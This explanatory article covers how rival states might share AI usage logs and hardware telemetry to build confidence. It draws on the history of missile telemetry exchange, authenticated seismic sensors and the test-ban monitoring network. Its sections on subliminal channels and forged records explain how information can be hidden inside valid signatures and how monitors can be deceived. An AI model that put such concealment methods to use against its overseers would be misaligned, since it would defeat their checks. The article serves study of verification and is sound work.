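# Sharing AI telemetry between states as a confidence-building measure

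## What states would share, and what they would have to trust

Sharing AI telemetry is a proposed way for rival states to reassure each other about their AI systems without handing those systems over. Telemetry is data that a system or its sensors send out about its operation. For AI, it would be standard records of what a system does or measurements of the machines that run it.

Suppose two rival states each run an AI system that searches software for security flaws. Each government declares that its system examines only its own networks, so that engineers can repair the flaws it finds. Each also knows that the same skill would help to break into the other's networks. Neither will show the other its model internals, which are the architecture, the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves). The internals are very valuable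 to a competitor, and a thief who copied the weights could run the system.

Telemetry is more direct evidence of how a state uses a model than even a full copy of the model would be. Weights show, at best, what a system can do, and they hold no record of the jobs its owner has given it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a monitoring scheme for rival states and treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. Inspecting the model would not reveal this violation, because the model itself is the one that was approved.

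Telemetry is also sensitive evidence. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the November 2024 US election, Brundage argued that outsiders need reason to believe that a developer's statements about how its technology is used are complete and accurate. He added that the information that would give them that reason may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

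### Confidence-building, verification and arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, usually non-binding, that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of misreading each other. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also counts some older agreements as confidence-building measures, including the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists information exchange first among the tested measures in its *Military confidence building measures*.

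Arms control requires more than confidence-building measures do. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) assessed the planned US–China dialogue and incident channel for AI. She concluded that the plan is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and it has no mechanism for enforcement or verification. She thought it fairer to judge the plan by whether it makes the rivals less opaque to each other and an accidental escalation less likely.

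Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, on the assumption that it may cheat. If one of the two states in the example sends the other a monthly log as reassurance, that is confidence-building. The same log could be used for verification if the two had signed a pact against scanning foreign networks and each checked the other's log for breaches. In practice the two categories overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 contained confidence-building measures with provisions for verifying them, and the UN's list has a category for observation and verification. A doubtful record matters more under a treaty, because a gap in the log may be evidence of a breach, whereas a gap in a voluntary log loses some goodwill. Most of the technical work on AI monitoring is meant for treaties, so its requirements are stricter than a first voluntary exchange would need.

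Voluntary exchanges have mostly relied on officials filling in forms, and the poor results partly explain the appeal of machine-made records. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit annual declarations about laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack the staff to complete them, and more lack the will. A state with no intention of violating the treaty may still submit wrong figures because two of its agencies failed to coordinate. Such errors raise the suspicions that the forms are meant to settle. Telemetry removes the need for overworked officials to compile the figures, but an official who wants to mislead other states could still do so.

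### Three kinds of record

A behavioural log is a time-ordered record of the requests an AI system received, the outputs it produced and the actions it took. For the flaw-finding system, it would show which network the system scanned, when, with which tools and on whose instruction. This record provides the most direct evidence of whether the system is being used for its declared purpose. It doesn't disclose the model's internals, although a competitor who collects enough outputs can use them to train an imitation. An accurate log of this system would also expose the operator, because it would list the host's own security flaws, including some not yet fixed.

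Chip measurements reveal far less about content. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes analog sensors that record quantities such as the power a data centre draws. An analyst uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The readings may also help to separate training, which changes a model's weights, from inference, which runs the finished model to produce outputs. Requests, outputs and purposes stay hidden, which protects the host but limits what the inspector can conclude. A power meter cannot show, for example, whose network a system is scanning. Baker and colleagues add that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. The paper covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months.

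The remaining kind is a record of data-centre traffic. A network tap is a device on a cable that copies whatever passes through. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. Each tap would compute a short fingerprint of the data, and an auditor could later challenge the host to produce the data behind a given fingerprint. When the traffic is recorded, the inspector learns almost nothing about its content, because the requests, outputs and model internals stay with the host. The fingerprints cover only data that crosses the boundary, so they would not record a computation whose inputs were already inside and whose results have not yet left.

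Cankaya expects aggregate figures, such as the total computation behind a model or the split between training and inference, to be too coarse to catch covert development or deployment under a treaty. He asks for evidence that can identify every individual run of a model, though he invites readers to tell him if this attempts too much. His argument is persuasive for a treaty that lists forbidden uses. But two states that want only some reassurance about scale could rely on the aggregate figures, and would risk less by sharing them.

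### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The fingerprints rely on a standard cryptographic tool, the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a quite different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash.

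Suppose the flaw-finding system did scan a foreign network one afternoon, and its owner later wants to alter the log to hide the scan. The hashes below are invented for illustration and are much shorter than real ones. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Log entry | Hash (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 14:02, scan network RIVAL-17 | 9f3a62c1 |
| 14:02, scan network HOME-17 | 41d7e80b |

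If the owner sent the hash 9f3a62c1 to the other state on the day of the scan, it made a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to the entry without revealing the contents. When the other state asks to see the entry three months later, it computes the hash of what it receives. The rewritten version gives 41d7e80b, which doesn't match the original hash, so the other state can tell that the entry was changed.

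Log entries are short and predictable, so a recipient could identify a hashed entry by hashing every likely entry until one matched. The owner must therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it opens the entry for inspection.

A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key and attached to data, that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows which key-holder or device produced the data and that nobody has altered it since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes applying this to chips, each of which would occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, or a hash of the snapshot, preferably signed by the chip.

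None of this ensures that a record is true. A hash fixes what the log contained on the day of the commitment, so if the owner falsely wrote HOME-17 from the start, the hash preserves the false entry. A signature is only as trustworthy as the device that holds the key. Cankaya says a state should never trust a digital chip that it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. The cryptography is easier than getting an accurate entry into the log, which depends on who built the recording device, who installed it and who guards it.

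### Who distrusts whom

The host state is the one whose systems are monitored, and the inspecting state receives and judges the evidence. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier, terms that Baker and colleagues borrow from computer security. In a mutual exchange, each state plays both roles, which gives both reason to want fair rules.

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which each side is a government working with all of its domestic companies. The host wants to break the rules without being detected, and the inspecting state wants to use inspections to steal weights, code and data. The inspecting state therefore has to worry that the host could use any monitoring device to evade the rules, while the host has to worry that the device could be used to spy on it.

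How strong the safeguards must be depends on what sort of cheat they are meant to stop. Cryptographers often design against an active adversary, who may do anything at all. Protection at that level tends to need costly methods or trusted hardware, as *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) explains. A covert adversary is a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Against such a party a system can let some cheating through, so long as it exposes cheats often enough to make the attempt a bad bet. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating does not pay when

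*probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.*

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter it.

The model is hard to apply to states because nobody can put a figure on the consequences of being caught cheating. A voluntary measure has no treaty to breach and no agreed penalty, though Puscas notes stern political reactions when states abruptly abandoned voluntary reporting. Excuses reduce the consequences further. A hash mismatch looks the same whether it comes from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or a fault in the checking software. Deterrence weakens if a host can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the arrangement soon collapses if the inspecting state treats every bug as bad faith. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for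 investigating anomalies, but admits that he does not yet know how to design one that would satisfy both. The model also does not help against a state that has decided to cheat openly.

Four questions decide how much a shared record is worth, and a record can fail any one of them while passing the rest.

- Is it authentic? A host could supply full, readable and discreet logs that its own officials had made up.
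- Is it complete? Every entry can be genuine while the work that matters runs on machines that feed nothing into the record.
- What does it show? A genuine and unbroken series of power readings still cannot tell defence from attack.
- What does it give away? A log can be true, whole and perfectly clear, and hand the rival a guide to one's unrepaired networks.

Completeness is probably the hardest of these to settle by technical means. Baker and colleagues divide the job into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones, which includes finding data centres that the host never mentioned. Taps and sensors cannot help with a building that the inspecting state does not know about. When a reader raised this objection to Cankaya's design in the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the reply was that the problem is very important but out of scope, because its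 solutions are more political than technical. An engineer can reasonably set the problem aside, but a government deciding whether to feel reassured has to consider undeclared data centres too.

### From hotlines to sensors

Proposals for confidence-building in AI began with simpler things than telemetry. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In the proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, named six measures:

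1. hotlines between governments for use in a crisis
2. shared reports of incidents that involve AI
3. published descriptions of a model or a whole system, such as system cards
4. watermarks and other means of tracing where a piece of content came from
5. joint red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and table-top exercises, in which the participants talk through a simulated emergency
6. the exchange of datasets and of tests for evaluating models

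System cards, in which a developer describes a system's intended uses, limits and test results, come closest to telemetry sharing. Readers need no access to the model, but Shoker and colleagues noted that outsiders struggle to check the contents, and that an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. For incident sharing, they left open what would count as an incident and how parties could ensure that reports are accurate while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Hotlines only work if the other side answers. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military did not take the US defence secretary's call.

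Diplomats have mostly kept to measures of this type. Puscas's 2024 suggestions to states included national AI strategies, common safety definitions, talks between militaries and sharing good practice in testing. They did not include sharing logs or sensor data, though delegates at the accompanying workshop mentioned incident reports and some way of signalling unexpected system behaviour. In September 2026 two scholars, one American and one Chinese, proposed red lines around nuclear command systems, a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government had endorsed the proposals.

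Engineers have meanwhile moved towards evidence that does not depend on anyone's word. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary of a meeting in May 2026, describes how more than 100 researchers met to work out how third parties could produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights. The programme included analog sensors. Baker and colleagues judge that states could in time build several independent layers of checks, but that the layers based on chips and sensors will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

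As of December 2026, there is no public record of any two states exchanging AI telemetry. A secret exchange is possible, but there is no evidence of one. The closest precedent is the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from missile flight tests.

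## Missile flight-test data shared under SALT II, START and New START

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to engineers on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union intercepted each other's transmissions for decades, and the 1991 START I treaty also required them to exchange recordings, without requiring either to disclose its missile designs.

### What a test flight reveals

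The broadcast reaches the ground as a stream of bits. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary on START I's telemetry rules, explains that bits are grouped into words and words into frames, with a recurring pattern of bits marking where a frame begins or ends. One position in the frame might hold the missile's acceleration and the next a fuel pressure. A listener who doesn't know the format receives only unlabelled numbers, though a patient analyst can work out what some of them mean.

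Arms-control analysts wanted the telemetry mainly to work out a missile's throw-weight and how many warheads it could release. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other devices for getting past defences. This is roughly the weight left after the last rocket stage burns out and drops away.

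An analyst can estimate throw-weight from acceleration, because acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. A stage with constant thrust grows lighter as it burns its propellant, so it accelerates harder:

*mass at ignition ÷ mass at burnout = acceleration at burnout ÷ acceleration at ignition.*

In an invented example, the engine of the last stage produces an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared at ignition and 80 at burnout, so the missile has lost three quarters of its mass, all of it propellant. If analysts estimate from the size of the stage that it held 9 tonnes of propellant, 3 tonnes remain at burnout. Subtracting 1 tonne for the empty stage gives a throw-weight of 2 tonnes. An error of 100 kilograms in the estimated weight of the empty stage would shift that result by 5 per cent, and SALT II used a difference of more than 5 per cent to tell a new type of missile from an old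 one.

Telemetry also reveals warhead releases. On a missile with several independently aimed warheads, the release mechanism turns towards one aim point, releases a reentry vehicle and moves on to the next. Each release makes the mechanism lighter, so the same thrust accelerates it more. The telemetry may also contain the release commands. SALT II counted the manoeuvres for releasing a reentry vehicle whether or not the missile released one, because otherwise a state could have rehearsed ten releases while dropping only three vehicles.

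### SALT II and the limits of a conditional ban

SALT II gave neither side a right to receive data, so each had to rely on its national technical means, the treaty term for the satellites, radars and listening posts a state uses to monitor another without entering its territory. The United States and Russia still collect most of the information they need for verification this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

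SALT II barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification and from impeding verification by deliberate concealment. Under an agreed interpretation, each side could transmit telemetry however it liked, including encrypted, but could not deliberately deny telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Encryption was therefore allowed unless the other side needed the encrypted data to verify compliance.

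The two sides had argued over this wording for months. Time reported that in tests over the Pacific in July 1978, the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data that its warheads sent back. That December the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, pressed the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, for a ban on denying telemetry when doing so impedes verification. The *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* records that Gromyko stressed the Soviet version of the condition. Vance then told him that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. In the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported that Gromyko had not contradicted him, but the Americans still lacked the agreed example they needed of what the wording prohibited.

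The Soviet Union encrypted data again that month in a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, according to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reported that, in response, Washington warned that such concealment would violate the new treaty. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 with the conditional wording in place.

An opponent of the treaty, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the December 1978 concession a "Catch 22". The phrase fits because an American official who wanted to prove a violation had to show that the hidden data were necessary for verification, but nobody can tell what an unreadable channel contains. The official could instead list the measurements that the United States lacked, but that would reveal what its listening equipment could and could not pick up.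 According to the American account, Soviet officials asked for this information in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two states discussed compliance. The Americans refused to give it. The Soviets maintained that the unencrypted data were enough.

In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet encryption violated SALT II (Reagan 1984). The United States had never ratified the treaty and had made clear in 1981 that it would not, though both governments had said they would keep respecting its terms. Reagan therefore treated the encryption as a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards. According to the Americans, one Soviet commissioner denied the charge but added that neither side had strict obligations under an unratified treaty.

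The encryption also made other disputes harder to settle. SALT II let each side test one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had declared the SS-X-24 as its choice. The United States suspected that the SS-X-25 was a second new type, which Reagan's report called a "probable" violation on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence. Moscow maintained that the SS-X-25 was a version of an old type. In that case, a single reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly convert the missile to carry several. The United States concluded that the SS-X-25 broke this rule too, but it had usable data from only one test.

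A year later Reagan (1985) dropped the word "probable" and declared the second new type a violation. These were US findings about a rival, based largely on intelligence that outsiders could not examine. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the treaty, Reagan abandoned SALT II's limits in 1986, citing encryption among other Soviet violations.

### START I: recordings and the means to read them

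START I largely removed the question of which data the other side needed. It required each state to broadcast the measurements from every flight test without encryption, apart from limited exceptions, and then to provide recordings. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* originally set a deadline of 50 days after the flight, which the parties later extended to 65. By then the testing state had to deliver:

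- tapes of all the telemetry that the missile had broadcast
- tapes of any data that the missile had recorded on board instead of broadcasting, if the testing state recovered them
- a summary of each tape that identified any gaps and, where possible, explained them
- the format of the data frames, including the position of each measurement
- the names of the measurements needed to work out acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of reentry vehicles, with formulas for converting the raw numbers into physical values
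- a profile of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared.

The sender had to explain only the measurements that bore on the treaty's limits. This protected the missile's designers, even though the recipient got the raw numbers for everything in the broadcast. The limits included a cap on the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*. The format rules also exempted signals that a reentry vehicle broadcast itself. The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, barred the recipient from publishing any of the material without agreement.

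To make the tapes readable, each state had to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines to the other within 120 days of signing the treaty, and supply a worked example of the data from one of its modern missiles. They later agreed that each would provide the other with playback equipment and install it at its own expense. The United States added some related equipment as a gesture of goodwill. A recipient that found a tape incomplete or unreadable could notify the sender, which had 30 days to explain the fault or, if possible, send a new copy.

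The protocol allowed narrow exceptions. When a reentry vehicle enters the atmosphere, charged particles form around it and block its radio signals, so a state could record the vehicle's measurements on board during this phase and recover the tape later. The United States could do the same for the whole flight of its Minuteman II, because redesigning that old missile would have been difficult and expensive. A state could also encrypt tests of retired types, and up to two tests a year of one existing type that it named in advance. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the missile's front section after it had separated, not data about the rocket stages or the release mechanism.

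The United States and the Soviet Union said they would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their flight tests 120 days after they signed START I, without waiting for it to enter into force. The American commentary describes this as a voluntary act with no legal connection to the treaty, which makes it a confidence-building measure in the strict sense. It would also have shown each side whether it could read the other's signals before any treaty obligation depended on its ability to do so.

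### New START: an exchange with no limit to check

START I expired in December 2009. During the talks on its successor, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the disagreement helped delay the new treaty, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing existing ones, so a rule that covered every flight would have revealed more about Russian weapons than about American ones.

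New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Its limits on deployed warheads and launchers did not depend on flight data, because the treaty had no cap on throw-weight and inspectors could check on site how many warheads a missile carried. The two states still agreed to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, to make their forces more transparent.

New START's terms were much looser than START I's. Each state chose which launches to share data from and left those broadcasts unencrypted. On every other launch, it could deny access to the signal by any method. The exchange excluded data from reentry vehicles. The sender had to describe the format of the data but no longer had to provide the names of key measurements or an acceleration profile. In February 2012, *Agreement Number 2 On the Amount of Telemetric Information* (2012) set how much the two sides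 would provide for each launch. They reached it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the body that implemented the treaty.

The United States and Russia agreed to share data on far fewer launches than New START allowed. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's yearly *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (land-based and submarine-launched missiles) provided for the exchange of data on one launch by each side for every year from 2011 to 2018, or eight launches each out of a possible 40. The published decisions end in April 2019 and do not show whether the data was delivered. The exchange was also slow. For launches in 2015, the commission made its decision on 19 April 2016, and the states then had 60 days to hand over the recordings. A recording of a launch in January 2015 could therefore be 17 months old when the other side received it.

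The Daily Signal, an outlet critical of the treaty, complained that American negotiators had downgraded telemetry from a verification tool to a transparency measure, and that sharing data from a single launch a year weakened even that. The description is accurate, but the treaty had no throw-weight limit for the data to verify, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. A more serious weakness is that a state choosing one flight a year can pick a routine test of a familiar missile and leave its rival uncertain about new ones. There is no public account of what either government learned from the exchanges.

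| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings to hand over | None | Every flight test | Up to five launches a year; the published decisions provided for one |
| Encryption | Lawful unless it impeded verification | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Unlawful only on launches put forward for exchange |
| Deadline | None | 50 days after the flight, later 65 | 60 days after a decision taken the following year |
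| Limits that flight data helped to check | Throw-weight and warheads per missile type | Total throw-weight and warheads | None |

In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, although Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits. In June 2023 the United States announced that its countermeasures would include withholding telemetry on its own missile launches. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty obligation on either state to share flight data.

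### Why a forged recording was risky

The State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, another annex to the START I protocol, allowed states to provide copies instead of the original tapes. The American commentary adds that a state could merge recordings from several tracking stations into one. Whoever edited the tapes could therefore alter the data, but the rival had probably recorded the same broadcast. Because the sender did not know which parts of the signal the rival had picked up, it could not tell which parts of the tape were safe to change. Even patchy interception could deter a state that would cheat only if it expected to escape detection.

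The treaty extended this protection to data that the missile did not broadcast. When a reentry vehicle recorded its measurements on board, the testing state had to broadcast measurements from the same vehicle before and after the radio blackout whenever possible. It also had to broadcast afterwards some of what the vehicle had recorded during the blackout. The other state could compare these broadcasts with the tape it received weeks later. According to the American commentary, the purpose of the broadcasts was to help the monitoring side verify that the tapes were authentic.

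Comparing an intercepted broadcast with the shared tape would not reveal a rigged sensor, because both would contain the same false figures. With missiles, some false data can still be detected, because a rival can track the flight by radar and check the reported acceleration against the path it measured. False fuel-pressure readings would be harder to expose.

Interception also depended partly on the state being observed. In *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, told arms-control officials that under START its satellites would need the Soviet Union to keep the power and other characteristics of its signals at least as they were. A weaker transmitter could have put the signal beyond the satellites' reach, even without encryption.

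Flight tests also made it easier to check whether recordings were missing, because satellites can detect the light and heat of a long-range missile launch. Under START I, the recipient could count the tests it had observed and ask for any missing tape. It could not demand measurements that the tester had never made, since the treaty did not require a state to measure any particular quantity. Under New START, a state could be confident that it had received the agreed recording and still learn nothing from it about the year's other tests.

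The START I data had a clear meaning because they could be checked against figures declared under the treaty. An acceleration profile, for example, could help to show whether a missile's throw-weight matched the declared figure. It could not show how a government planned to use the missile, or how many warheads were on missiles already in silos. Under New START, the same kind of data could add to a general picture of Russian or American missiles, but there was no agreed figure to check them against.

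Both sides worried about revealing secrets, whether they were testing missiles or monitoring the other's tests. The testing state risked revealing how its missiles performed, so START I limited the measurements it had to explain. As the SALT II disputes had shown, the monitoring state risked exposing its intelligence methods. START I reduced this risk by entitling each state to a full recording, so it could complain about a gap in a tape without revealing what it had or had not intercepted.

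### Checking data that never leaves a building

An AI system in a data centre does not broadcast telemetry as a missile does during a flight test. The host can write its own log, sign it and commit to it with a hash, but the inspecting state has no second copy to compare it with. Satellites may show that the building exists and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not which networks the system has scanned.

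One replacement for the American listening posts is a device inside the building, such as a sensor that signs its readings or a counter on the chips. It could produce the second record, but the host would have to allow it in and might tamper with it. The listening posts needed no Soviet permission, and Soviet engineers had no chance to tamper with them.

The networks that an AI system touches could supply evidence more like intercepted telemetry. The owner of the flaw-finding system promises to scan only its own networks. If the system scans a foreign network at 14:02, equipment on that network may log the probe. The foreign state then has a record that the system's owner did not write and cannot edit. If the owner's log shows a domestic scan at that minute, or nothing at all, the foreign state has grounds for a challenge. But an operator can route a scan through computers in other countries,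 which makes it hard to trace. And a system that looks for flaws in a downloaded copy of widely used software leaves no trace on anyone's network, even if its owner later uses what it finds to attack a rival.

If outsiders can use a system, the inspecting state could build its own record by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts and keeping the answers. It could later check whether those requests and answers appear in the host's log. The host would not know which entries the inspecting state could check, just as a missile tester did not know which parts of its broadcast the other side had recorded. The method would test only the part of the log that covers outside customers, so it would not work for a military system, which has none.

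## Seismic sensors on a rival's territory

The United States recorded Soviet missile tests from listening posts outside Soviet territory, but a distant seismometer can miss a small underground nuclear explosion. Treaties to limit nuclear tests therefore raised the prospect of one state placing its own sensors on another's territory. The inspecting state would fear forged readings, and the host would fear that the sensors might transmit more than the two had agreed.

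In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a system for verifying a complete test ban, with seismometers on the parties' territory, according to Corden's history of the ban. Soviet negotiators objected to inspections without a prior commitment to stop testing, arguing that such inspections would help American spies. Thirty years later the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was still weighing how much stations inside the monitored country would contribute. It wanted assurance that the network could defeat any credible attempt to deceive it.

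One way around the mutual suspicion was to staff seismic stations with scientists from both sides. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed to set up three stations in each country with US and Soviet scientists at each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging*. Scientists who watch each other all day can do without much of the cryptography that a permanent network of unattended stations needs.

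### Three ways to protect a reading

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, spent years working on the unattended station. The simplest protection is for the sensor to encrypt everything it sends with a key that only its owner knows. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example of how this exposes a forgery. The sensor takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits together. If the host substitutes a fake transmission, decrypting it with the owner's key produces an essentially random string. The chance that such a string ends in 16 zeros is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

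Encryption deals with the inspecting state's worry but makes the host's worse. A device meant to report tremors could also report passing military convoys, and the host would see only scrambled data. Few governments would let a rival install one.

The sensor could instead send each reading unencrypted, followed by an authentication code, a short string that it computes from the reading and a secret key. The host can then read the data, but it needs the key to tell whether the string is an authentication code or a concealed report. A host with the key can also attach valid codes to false readings.

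Simmons describes a compromise for systems with one shared key. The owner changes the key for every message and gives the host the old key as soon as the message has gone through. The host then checks that the message contained only the agreed data, but the message has already left the country. Simmons notes that the host may find the risk unacceptable if the message is very long.

A shared key also fails in a public dispute. If the inspecting state announces that its sensor recorded a forbidden test, the host can reply that the inspecting state forged the record, since anyone with the key could have. A neutral government cannot tell which state is right.

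Digital signatures remove the need for a shared key. The host can use the public key to check every message before letting it out, but it cannot forge one. However, the sensor's owner may have kept a copy of the secret key when it built the device, which would let it fabricate readings that incriminate the host.

Simmons's solution was to have every party sign the data. His 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes a chain of two or more authentication channels, in which each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. In a simple version, the inspecting state's device signs the reading, the host's device signs the result, and a third country's device signs that. A forger would need all three keys. If the host later published its own key to disown an embarrassing record, the other two states could still rely on theirs.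 No party has to keep data secret from the others, and an arbiter can check the record afterwards.

After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons called this a complete technical solution. It is complete only under the paper's assumptions that a working sensor system exists and that any cheating consists of manipulating its data. The proof does not cover a host that leaves the data alone but interferes with what the sensor measures.

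### A message inside the signature

Simmons himself discovered another reason for the host's distrust. In many signature schemes, a single message has a huge number of valid signatures because the signing device mixes in a fresh random number each time. If the device instead chooses that number deliberately, its choice of signature can carry information.

Suppose the owner has set up its sensor so that one kind of valid signature means 0 and another means 1. Each accurate reading then carries one hidden bit out of the country. The host finds nothing to object to, because the reading is accurate and the signature is valid. Simmons named this the subliminal channel.

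A hidden message can be much longer than one bit, and in the two schemes that Simmons analysed in the 1985 paper, it can be as long as the open message. The sensor uses the hidden message in place of the random number, and the owner, who knows the sensor's secret key, can recover the message from the signature. According to Simmons, an outsider would find it as hard to detect the channel as to break the signature scheme. Another mathematician broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's presentation, but the other scheme did not depend on the broken one.

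In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) traces the discovery to a negotiating problem. In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Ten bits are enough to number each of 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even the earliest subliminal channels, which hid only a couple of bits in each message, could therefore have revealed a missile's position in about five messages. By 1998, a single signature from the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

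The host can scramble any pattern that the sensor has planted in its signatures. In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) places the host between the sensor and the inspecting state as an "active warden", which mixes its own random numbers into whatever passes through. The inspecting state can still confirm that a message came from its sensor, and the host cannot use its position to forge one.

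This protection requires the inspecting state to send the sensor random questions for every message and check the answers, all of which pass through the host. The answers convince the inspecting state at the time but leave it no proof to show a third party. Desmedt offered a second design that produces lasting signatures, but conceded that it was less practical. A sensor could also leak information through tiny variations in the timing of its transmissions, which digital scrambling does not affect. Desmedt relied on separate work by Simmons to prevent such leaks.

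### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring network was to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* reported that 314 of these facilities were complete or under construction. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* describes what each of the four types of station detects.

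| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | Underwater explosions |
| Infrasound (sound too low to hear) | 60 | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles and gases) | 80 | Atmospheric explosions, and whether an underground or underwater explosion was nuclear |

The network reverses the ownership Simmons had in mind, because the state that hosts a station usually runs it, under the authority of the test-ban organisation in Vienna. The United States, for example, is responsible for 37 stations, according to Sandia Lab News. A host has less to fear from a sensor it operates itself, but the other members have more reason to suspect the readings.

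Digital signatures are particularly useful when many states take part, because with a shared key, every state that could check the data could also forge it. For this reason, a 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many states.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system works. A security device at the station generates the secret key and signs each block of data. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the national data centres of member states receive the data and check the signature. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use that data to detect events. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders, and the station reports the state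 of the switch to the Vienna centre. Commands to the station also need signatures, so that an outsider can't secretly recalibrate it.

A valid signature is of little use unless the recipient knows whose key made it. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* describes how one international monitoring body dealt with this from 1999. The paper does not name the body, but its sensors and politics closely resemble those of the test-ban network. Every critical step required more than one person. A team of observers watched each station generate its keys and sent the public key to headquarters under their own signatures. A minimum number of officers then had to agree before the station's key became valid.

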